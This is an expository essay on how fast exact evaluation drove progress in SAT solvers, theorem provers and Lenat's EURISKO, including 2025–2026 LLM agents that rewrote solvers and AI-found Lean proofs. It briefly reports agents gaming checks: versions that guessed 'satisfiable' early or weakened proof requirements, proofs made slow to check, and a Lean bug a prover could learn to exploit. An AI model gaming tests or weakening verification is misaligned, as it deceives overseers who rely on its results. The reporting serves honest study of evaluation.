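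Solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth allow a cleaner comparison because he wrote them all in the same style and without special hardware tricks. His plain DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Both can check an assignment exactly and quickly, but only the CDCL solver gained from the faster computer. If every extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, so a method also has to avoid most of the search. Clause learning helps with that, but it isn't always enough. Grasp already had it and solved only three more problems on the new computer.

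The choice of problems may have favoured the new solvers. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and researchers have often used this set to tune solvers. In a separate project, the SAT Museum, Biere and colleagues ran 25 past competition winners on the same hardware, with problems from seven years. On the 2022 problems the solvers ranked almost in order of age, with the winners from 2020 to 2022 at the top and Grasp at the bottom.

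The time-leap experiment also used only one processor core per solver, which leaves out much of what modern hardware can do. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2026) compares a parallel solver on 3,072 cores with a strong single-core solver and reports speedups from about 3 times on some problems to over 200,000 times on others. A speedup greater than the number of cores suggests that the parallel solver found a shorter route to the answer as well as dividing up the work.

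The gains in problems solved are smaller. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the 2026 competition, gives the best results at three scales. The best single-core solver solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the best 32-core solver solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the only qualified 800-core entrant solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds. The 800-core solver had up to 32 times as much processor time per problem as the single-core solver and solved 9% more problems, though it also finished much sooner.

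### SATLUTION: agents that rewrite whole solvers

To judge whether a code change improves a solver as a whole, developers usually compare PAR-2 scores over many problems. PAR-2 is the average solving time, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit, so a lower score is better.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, automated both the writing and the judging of such changes. Their system, SATLUTION, extends the approach of Google's AlphaEvolve from single files to whole programs with tens of thousands of lines. It began with five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles:

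1. A planning agent, based on a language model, reviews the code and earlier results and proposes changes.
2. A coding agent edits the solver.
3. The system compiles the new version and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. It runs the solver on harder problems with known answers, and checks every assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability.
5. If the solver passes, 800 computers test it on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the results go back to the agents.

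With 400 problems and a limit of 5,000 seconds each, a full test takes at most 2 million seconds, or about 556 CPU-hours, not counting the proof checks. The actual time is probably much lower. Judging by the 2025 competition's official results, its winner used about 150 CPU-hours on that year's 400 problems, two-thirds of it on problems it failed to solve. The 800 computers finished a test in roughly an hour. Even at the maximum, 70 tests would take about 39,000 CPU-hours, only slightly more than the search for the Pythagorean triples proof, and one test would use less than half of Stockfish's average of 57 processor-days per change.

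The agents never saw the 2025 competition problems during development. On those problems, the three best SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 out of 400, while the competition's top two entrants solved 334 and 331 on the same hardware. The entrants' official scores were 327 and 321 because the competition used different machines. The SATLUTION results are good evidence that the agents had done more than adapt the code to the 2024 problems. The best SATLUTION solver's 13-problem lead over the top entrant is more convincing if there were few problems that only one of the two solved.

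Yu and colleagues are not quite right to describe the competition winners as human-designed. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that the 2025 winner's developers had also used language models to improve an existing solver.

SATLUTION rejected at least 24 versions. Eleven crashed on some problems, four failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and nine performed much worse than before. Exact checking of answers would not have caught those nine, because a slow solver can still give correct answers to every problem it solves.

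### What the human-written parts contributed

People wrote the program that tested the solvers, the process that turned the results into feedback, and the original rules for the agents. The rules explained basic SAT methods, required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, and banned shortcuts that worked only on particular problems. In an early trial without these rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much weaker solvers. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proof requirements.

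That leaves at most 5 useful cycles out of 20, compared with up to 46 out of 70 in the main run, if each cycle produced one version. The comparison is rough because the trial was short and came before the system was finished, but it suggests that the rules greatly raised the share of useful cycles, while the checks dealt with the remaining bad versions. The agents also added their own rules after failures, but Yu and colleagues found that agents with only self-written rules consistently did worse because they had no stable starting point.

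The choice of score affected what the agents improved. While the main measure was the number of problems solved, the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable problems. When the team added PAR-2 scores, after cycle 33, the agents turned to solving satisfiable problems faster. Yu and colleagues had withheld PAR-2 until then to discourage tricks that would improve the competition score without making a better solver. Exact checks keep a solver from getting credit for wrong answers, but the designers still have to decide how to score correct ones.

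SATLUTION also reveals much less about individual changes than Fishtest does, because each version could combine many of them. By the end, the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of code, and the changes were so entangled that the team could not measure what each contributed. Some of the added code may do nothing, but outsiders can't easily check because the system is closed-source.

### Solvers for a single kind of problem

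Earlier attempts to use language models had changed much less of a solver. *SolSearch* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite individual functions, which improved the PAR-2 score of the widely used solver Z3 by about 11% on 40 chess-knight puzzles. *AutoSAT* (Sun and colleagues) used models to rewrite a solver's heuristics. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat, a classic solver from the 2000s, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

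By September 2026, agents could write complete solvers from scratch. Green, Le Goues and Brown divided a large collection of competition problems into 189 families and had agents write a specialised solver for each. An agent had two hours of working time and ten full tests. It saw results for 80% of the family's problems, and the researchers kept the rest for the final comparison. They compared each new solver with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the problems the agent saw.

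The specialised solvers' PAR-2 scores were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better with checking time included. The solvers did about as well on the hidden problems as on the ones the agents had seen, so there was little overfitting. A general solver built from over a hundred early versions won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers were eligible only for separate prizes that year, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page.

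Many of the new solvers identified the kind of problem a formula came from. One, for instance, detected formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by counting rooks and rows. The agents chose methods from decades of published research rather than inventing new algorithms. This helps explain why, on average, an agent's first submission, after 28 minutes, already scored 1.7 times better than the existing solvers.

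A complete run cost $37 on average, of which 91% was spent on the language model that proposed and wrote the solvers and 9% on testing them. The low cost of testing is consistent with the idea that cheap, reliable evaluation helps search methods improve with more computing power, but the quality of the proposed solvers clearly mattered too.

Including proof-checking time sometimes reversed the result. For one family, the specialised solver scored 917 times better without checking time but 3.6 times worse with it, because the agent had found a quick way to produce proofs that took a very long time to check. The agents had to minimise a score that counted only the solver's running time, so they had little reason to avoid proofs that were slow to check.

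The checks also had faults. When Green and colleagues ran each specialised solver on the other families, the checkers rejected answers from seven combinations of solver and family. One rejection exposed a bug that dropped minus signs from some very long clauses. The other six were false alarms caused by a bug in a tool that prepares proofs for the checker. The team also read through the agents' work for cheating and other violations, and had to repeat 7 of the 567 runs.

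Agents have since had similar success with SMT solvers, which handle formulas that include arithmetic and other mathematics. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a solver, written entirely by an agent over about a month, that solved more linear-arithmetic problems than the winner of that category in the 2026 SMT competition. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), agents improved an established solver, cvc5, only by changing its settings. Getting solvers to produce proofs has been harder to automate. *LLM2SMT* (2026) reports that an agent needed substantial human guidance to make its solver write proofs that the checker would accept, and that some proofs still failed.

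Correct answers do not guarantee that an agent has implemented the intended method. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) concerns solvers that try to satisfy as many clauses as possible when they cannot satisfy all of them. It identifies a central problem in making sure that agents implement the intended algorithm rather than just write code that works on the available tests.

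## Theorem provers and the exact checking of finished proofs

A logical formula with finitely many variables has finitely many assignments, so a SAT solver with enough time always finishes. Theorem provers work in richer logics, with statements about all whole numbers or all triangles, where the search for a proof may never end. Theorem provers are difficult to account for if search methods improved with more computing power because evaluation was fast and reliable. Programs could check proofs exactly in the 1960s, but the provers' results were disappointing for decades.

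### Checking a proof line by line

A formal proof breaks an argument into very small steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes them as so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Here is a proof with three lines:

1. If 4 divides n, then 2 divides n. (already proved)
2. 4 divides n. (assumption)
3. 2 divides n. (from lines 1 and 2)

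The third line uses a rule that permits "B" once "A" and "if A then B" both appear in the proof. A program checks this step by comparing symbols, without needing a definition of "divides". Line 1 must consist of the word "if", the contents of line 2, the word "then" and the contents of line 3.

Suppose a prover has the first two lines and is searching for the third. It could instead write "4 divides n or 5 divides n", then "4 divides n or 6 divides n", and so on forever. Every line would be valid, but the proof would never be finished. The checker would return the same result for this attempt as for one that is a step from the end, namely that there are no mistakes so far and the proof is incomplete.

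A sudoku solver can abandon a grid when two digits clash, and a SAT solver can turn back when a clause comes out false. A prover gets no such signal from a line that is true but useless, because the line contradicts nothing. A prover that works backwards from the theorem can sometimes rule out an intermediate goal by finding a counterexample, but no test does this in every case. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it has a proof. When a search fails, it is often unclear whether the statement is unprovable or just difficult to prove.

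### Resolution and the Robbins conjecture

In 1965 the logician Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference designed for computers. It derives "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a or c". It also fills in variables. Given "x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", it sets x to 12 and derives "12 is even". A resolution prover assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. Robinson proved that if a contradiction follows from the assumptions, an exhaustive search will eventually find it.

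An exhaustive search would eventually find a proof if one existed, but it could take too long to be practical. If each step has ten plausible continuations and the shortest proof takes 20 steps, a full search covers up to 10^20 sequences. A machine a thousand times faster can reach proofs only three steps longer in the same time. When the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, he gave this combinatorial explosion as a main reason for the field's disappointing results.

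Provers therefore needed a way to score unfinished proofs. Many gave priority to short clauses, since the search ends when it derives the empty clause. Clause length is a sensible but biased guide, because some proofs have to go through long clauses before reaching shorter ones.

The best-known success of this kind of search came in 1996. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them let the terms of a sum change order and grouping freely. The third is

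n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". Every Boolean algebra satisfies all three equations, and Robbins wanted to know whether anything else does.

William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote EQP, a theorem prover for equations. It treated x + y and y + x as the same expression, gave priority to short equations and discarded very long ones. In October 1996, after about eight days on one workstation processor, it proved that only Boolean algebras satisfy the three equations. The proof relied on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had shown that it would be enough to find two elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c). A program can check the finished proof almost instantly.

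On a machine a hundred times slower, the same search would have taken more than two years, so computing power clearly mattered. But the problem also suited EQP unusually well. Its few axioms were short equations, and favoring short equations turned out to be a good way to find the proof. Provers later settled other questions in algebra, but faster machines did not lead to a series of famous theorems, and most mathematicians continued to work without provers.

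### Learning which steps look promising

Provers improved much faster once they could learn from finished proofs how to judge unfinished ones. Polu and colleagues (2022) compared formal mathematics to games such as chess and Go, in which a program can also tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Their prover worked in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A language model proposed the next step and estimated the length of the remaining proof, and the search prioritized the goals that looked closest to a proof. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data for the next round.

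With the same checker and total computing budget, alternating between search and training worked far better than search alone, so the learning must explain the gain. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that the prover raised the record on miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-competition problems, from 29.3% to 41.2%.

Better guidance also makes faster computers more useful. If the model in the earlier example narrows ten plausible steps to two at each point, a 20-step proof is one of about a million sequences instead of 10^20. A thousandfold speedup then adds ten steps to the longest proof the search can find, instead of three.

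### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same idea on a much larger scale. DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and described the method in *Nature* in November 2025:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean. A wrong translation does little harm here, because it still gives the prover a definite statement to prove or disprove.
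2. A neural network trains on code and mathematical text, and then on Lean proofs that people have written.
3. The system tries to prove or disprove each statement. The network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof needs. Lean carries out each step, rejects it if it is illegal, and returns the goals that remain.
4. A tree search spends more time on the branches that the network rates highly.
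5. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on it. It can then solve harder statements, which provide more training data.
6. For a very hard problem, the system generates many variants of it and trains on those too, so that it can learn from the ones it manages to solve.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

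Lean determined which steps were legal and which proofs the network learned from. The network, rather than Lean, estimated whether an unfinished proof was promising. Its estimates were approximate, as they are in the best chess and Go programs, but a bad estimate only wasted time and could not produce a false theorem.

Exact checking therefore seems to have helped most once provers could use the results from finished proofs to estimate how promising unfinished ones were. This required a learning method, millions of practice problems and the computing power to attempt them, none of which resolution provers had. The explanation based on evaluation still holds in a weaker form, but so does the one based on scarce computing power, since nobody could have trained AlphaProof's network on the computers of 1970.

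By July 2025, however, a model could find olympiad proofs without using a formal checker in its search. That month an experimental OpenAI language model reached the gold-medal standard at that year's olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) noted that the model had not used Lean or any other tool.

### What Lean contributed to the proofs of 2026

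By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The checker's part in this varied a good deal.

Proof checking was part of the search in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing Lean proofs and checking them solved the same Erdős problems, so a simple loop can be enough with a strong enough language model, though it cost more on the hardest problems.

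A checker can also confirm parts of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people can break a problem into small pieces, solve them one at a time and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. The check of each piece is exact, but it doesn't show whether the whole proof needs that piece.

In other cases the checker only confirmed a result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A different company then wrote the Lean version of the disproof, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover*.

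OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, which gives a success rate of about 9%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

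Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. Most results were therefore released without one, and OpenAI promised to add more formal versions as it obtained them. For those results, the model can't have relied on a Lean check of the complete proof to determine that it had succeeded. Lean may still have checked parts of the arguments or supplied training data, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't address either possibility. The model's judgement of its finished proofs was good but not exact. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others.

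The most famous result in computer science from that release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT, to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies nearly every constraint from those where no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains this roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

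OpenAI published a Lean version of this proof, but did not say in its announcement whether the model had used Lean to find it. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. It builds a completely new kind of code by what she called "some crazy recursive construction". Until specialists had worked through the proof, the Lean version was the main reason to believe it.

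That kind of confirmation used to take a great deal of work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. At that rate, a 145-page paper would take nearly three years. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalising a research paper of that length with AI in about 36 hours. For most of the history of theorem proving, then, checking was fast only for proofs already written in formal language, and few mathematicians had the time to write them.

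The largest formal proofs are now far too long for a person to check by reading. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of functions that govern how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

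The same month, OpenAI proved how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies and is used in MRI scanners and mobile phones. The standard algorithm takes about N log N operations for N samples. The new proof shows that about N times the square root of log N are necessary and sufficient, up to factors of tiny powers of log N.

*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger known as Ikesan rebuilt and rechecked the Lean version within a day. The build took about four hours on an Apple computer. Ikesan looked for unfinished steps and extra axioms and found none. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed, which is good evidence that it could distinguish the right theorem from a similar wrong one. Like the Unique Games release, however, this check of a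 finished proof doesn't show whether Lean helped to find the proof.

Even an exact checker is only as reliable as its code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a tiny, invalid proof of a theorem whose real formal proof runs to 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a bug might go unnoticed for years in ordinary use, but a prover that trains on whatever the checker accepts could stumble on it once and learn to exploit it.

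### What a proof checker cannot judge

As Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its axioms and assumptions. It can't confirm that the statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this can prove a valid theorem about the wrong kind of subtraction. This is why Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all their proofs.

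A theorem's statement is usually much less work to read than its proof. One of OpenAI's October results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. Its proof fills 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. People still have to read the formal statements, and four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that they matched the original problems.

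A correct statement may also matter less than it appears to, and a proof checker cannot measure its theoretical or practical importance. The Fourier theorem covers only the number of additions of weighted values, not the time spent moving data through memory, which dominates the running time of real programs. Maier calculates that with a million samples, the new method could cut the number of operations by a factor of four or five at most, and unknown constants could eliminate even that gain. The theorem is a major advance in complexity theory but will change very little in an MRI scanner.

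On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other mathematicians objected to AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). All 25 had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real aim, which is understanding. In effect, they accused the companies of gaming that proxy, even though the proofs are all correct. A solution used to mean that someone had found a new idea, which mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn it. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 第一财经, summarises their fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop.

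Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), arguing that ideas of understanding, and even of valid proof, have changed before. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, were already too long for any one mathematician to absorb. OpenAI has moved some way towards the medallists' view. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that October, it calls its manuscripts a form of raw research data, which it asked outside experts to help turn into understanding.

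Both sides are arguing about problems that people had already chosen. Erdős, Khot and Riemann had decided what was worth asking, so the provers of 2026 rarely had to. A program that picks its own questions, as AM did when it searched for interesting concepts, can't use a proof checker to judge which ones are worth asking, because the checker would accept a correct proof of "1 + 1 = 2" as readily as one of the Riemann hypothesis.

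## EURISKO and the judging of self-written rules

Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing. EURISKO worked on several subjects with very different kinds of feedback, so it allows a rough comparison of better and worse evaluation within one program.

### How AM found concepts and scored them

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 rules of thumb that Lenat had written by hand. It used some rules to propose new concepts, some to find examples and patterns, and some to score how interesting the results were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on whichever had the highest score, and added new tasks generated by its rules. It had no particular theorem to prove.

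*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a step that led AM from a test for whether two sets are equal towards the idea of number. The test took an element from the first set, confirmed that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated this until nothing was left. Random pairs of sets almost never passed, and AM had a rule for loosening any test that rarely succeeds. One looser version skipped the confirmation and removed one element from each set at a time. It succeeded when both sets ran out together, so it tested whether they had the same number of elements.

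AM went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. A rule that favoured extreme cases led it to numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and at the fact that each number has only one factorisation into primes.

AM did not prove its conjectures. It tested them on examples, and these checks were quick and exact, but they could not show whether a concept was interesting. One of Lenat's scoring rules gave extra credit to any class in which exactly one member had some interesting property. The rule applied to factorisation because exactly one factorisation of each number consists entirely of primes, which a mathematician would agree is important. It also applied because exactly one factorisation contains a 1, namely the number itself times 1. Both observations are true, but the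 second leads to little further mathematics. AM also could not predict that unique factorisation would matter more to mathematics than Goldbach's conjecture.

This kind of scoring was good enough for roughly the first 200 discoveries. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM's hit rate then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought this happened because the rules suited sets better than arithmetic. He added some new rules by hand, which raised the hit rate slightly, and then set out to build a program that could write such rules itself.

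### Rules that could edit rules

EURISKO stored every concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for example, had slots for the gun's categories, the damage it did, and the unit's creator. Units also had Worth scores from 0 to 1000, and Lenat explains that the gun had two. As a weapon, its score fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to make it harmless. As a subject for research, its score fell from 500 to 400, because EURISKO had spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found nothing useful.

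Each broad topic, such as games or number theory, had its own agenda of tasks. EURISKO chose a topic, worked on it for minutes to days, and recorded how long each task took and which rules had succeeded. The rules were units, like the concepts, so a rule for improving concepts could also change another rule or itself.

One attempt at this involved a rule called H12, which had been useful many times. EURISKO had another rule for generalising anything with such a good record. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower test to confirm that it was. The quick test joined its conditions with AND, so EURISKO made a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the slower test no more often than H12 did and its quick test took about as long to run, so the change only added false alarms.

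EURISKO identified the mistake from its records and deleted the copy. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. One failure wasn't enough to determine which rule was right, and most were likely to be too broad. EURISKO therefore gave each rule only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how each one performed. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

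EURISKO had made a program-level judgement here and apparently got it right. The judgement was fairly easy, because the edit affected false alarms and running time, which are both simple to record. It was also fairly easy to judge a rule that improved itself. This rule proposed so many new concepts that it used a great deal of computing time. When EURISKO applied the rule to itself, the result was a version that ran only when there was plenty of spare time. The new version gained Worth while the original lost it, and EURISKO eventually retired the original.

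Many other edits had no effect. Lenat found that a surprising share of EURISKO's attempts to generalise rules produced rules that behaved just like the originals.

### Designing fleets through simulated battles

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to over 100 pages. A ship had about 50 features with roughly 10 possible values each, so a single ship had about 10^50 possible designs, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Tactics hardly mattered in most battles, so the result depended mainly on the fleet's design.

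Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then repeated a cycle like this:

1. It altered the fleet, discarded any illegal designs, and simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
2. It compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, any one of which could explain why the winner was better.
3. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles.
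4. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.
5. It used the rules that remained to guide later alterations.

The extra battles in step 4 were necessary because a win shows which fleet is better but not why. Even so, EURISKO sometimes got the reason wrong. Energy guns failed because of armour, but they also could not hit anything at long range. EURISKO attributed the failure to range and wrote a rule against carrying many weapons that are useless at some ranges. Lenat said the rule was still good advice.

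By 1982 EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game. That is enough time for 2,600 battles of 30 minutes or 39,000 battles of 2 minutes, but EURISKO also needed some of it to analyse the results. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles, which would mean they averaged less than eight minutes each.

The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of the other players had about 20 faster ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5. But EURISKO had started with far more ships, and after four exchanges it had 46 left and its opponent had 1. The game's designers had analysed the problem with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and had concluded that about 20 giant ships would be best.

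EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, the first time Lenat had played the game. The organisers then changed the game's rules and published the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year a week would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet. But many of the rules EURISKO had written in 1981 still applied. One was to favour designs that were nearly as extreme as possible, and it quickly led EURISKO to a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. EURISKO won again. This is the best evidence that its self-written rules had lasting value, although Lenat did not report a run without them. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if EURISKO won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

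### Loopholes that counted as wins

Many of EURISKO's best ideas were loopholes. In one simulated battle, a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet, and the enemy could never hit it. EURISKO made it a rule to include one such ship. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the battle went badly, he could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start again as many times as necessary. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

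EURISKO also exploited a loophole in the rule for crew damage. A hit reduced a crew to the next lower power of 10, so a crew of 82 would fall to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 on board and the ship fought as well as before.

The simulator correctly counted these battles as wins, because the tricks were legal and Lenat's goal was to win the tournament. The score matched the goal, so EURISKO was not gaming the measure. If the goal had been to design good warships, using the same tricks would clearly have been gaming the measure, and Lenat accepted that few of them applied to real navies. Whether a search is exploiting a flaw in its evaluation can therefore depend on what its user wants.

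One of EURISKO's stranger ideas was to give each fighter just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier ship, and to discard the equipment on arrival. According to Lenat, EURISKO found this idea more or less by accident and did not identify it as important.

Lenat did part of the judging. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he reviewed the results, deleted rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours, that comes to about 108 reviews, with roughly 90 battles between reviews if Johnson's total is right. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

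This makes it hard to predict what a faster computer would have achieved. A machine a thousand times faster would have done 12 hours' work in 43 seconds, but Lenat would have needed just as long to read the results. To use the extra speed, EURISKO would have had to do much more work between reviews, and Lenat reported that some of the errors he caught would have wasted a great deal of time before EURISKO corrected them.

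### Chips, mathematics and EURISKO's own code

EURISKO's other clear success was designing three-dimensional computer chips. For each candidate device, it worked out what the device computed and looked for advantages such as smaller size, higher speed or lower power use. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and Lenat puts the total computing time at ten times that of the fleet search. EURISKO found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, which Lenat's team adopted as the basic building block of its designs. It also produced useful layout rules, such as running wires north–south in one metal layer and east–west in the next.

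These evaluations also relied on human help. James Gibbons, a chip expert at Stanford, decided early on that EURISKO was working at too low a level, and the team switched it to a more abstract description of circuits. One successful design came from a bug. EURISKO had removed a check on the edges of its grid, so it treated the left and right edges as neighbours and found a remarkably small memory cell that would work only if built on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist. Unlike the loopholes in Traveller's rules, this one existed only in the simulation.

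In mathematics, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them as interesting, which people later confirmed. The 200 included 11 valuable new rules and 7 useful new types of slot. Lenat estimated that EURISKO spent about a quarter of this time trying to create rules and slots. By that estimate, each valuable rule or useful slot type took about seven hours, while each of the other interesting concepts took about two.

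None of the new rules was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. One of the better ones recommended looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using the inverse for the first time. EURISKO had found that multiplying numbers was quick but that listing all the ways to factorise one was slow. The rule is sensible, but it is as much about programming as about mathematics.

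EURISKO had even less success with its own code. LISP has two tests for equality. EQ checks whether two items are the same object in memory, while the slower EQUAL checks whether their contents match. EURISKO found that running EQ first made EQUAL faster, which exposed a small bug in that version of LISP. It then tried replacing EQUAL with EQ throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most replacements caused errors, because two separate lists can have the same contents. Replacing EQ with EQUAL usually did nothing useful. Lenat compared large programs to machines with thousands of parts in unstable balance, where a random change is far more likely to break something than to improve it.

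This record fits the evaluation explanation, but it can't separate the effect of evaluation from other possible causes. EURISKO did best at designing fleets and chips, where it could simulate a candidate and measure how well it met a definite goal. It did worse in mathematics, where it had to guess what would prove interesting. But it also spent much longer on fleets and chips, and Lenat suggested two other reasons for the weak results in mathematics. Great mathematicians had already explored the subject thoroughly, and he had represented it in a rigid, traditional way.

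### Which subjects a program can experiment on

Lenat thought a discovery program had to be able to test its ideas. *The Nature of Heuristics*, his report for the research centre Xerox PARC, called this observability and described it as the most constraining requirement on the choice of subject. A program might propose promising experiments in molecular biology, but somebody would have to carry them out in a laboratory. The easiest subjects were those a computer could represent completely, such as mathematics, programming and games.

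By this standard, mathematics and LISP were good choices, even though EURISKO did relatively poorly at both. Being able to run experiments is therefore not enough. EURISKO could quickly test whether a number was prime or a function returned the right answer, but those results didn't show whether a concept or rule would be worth keeping.

A simulator also limits what a program can discover. Lenat gives the example of a program that learns physics from a simulation of Newton's laws. It might rediscover those laws or find a more elegant way to write them. A faster computer could speed up those discoveries, but the program could never discover relativity, because the simulation doesn't include it.

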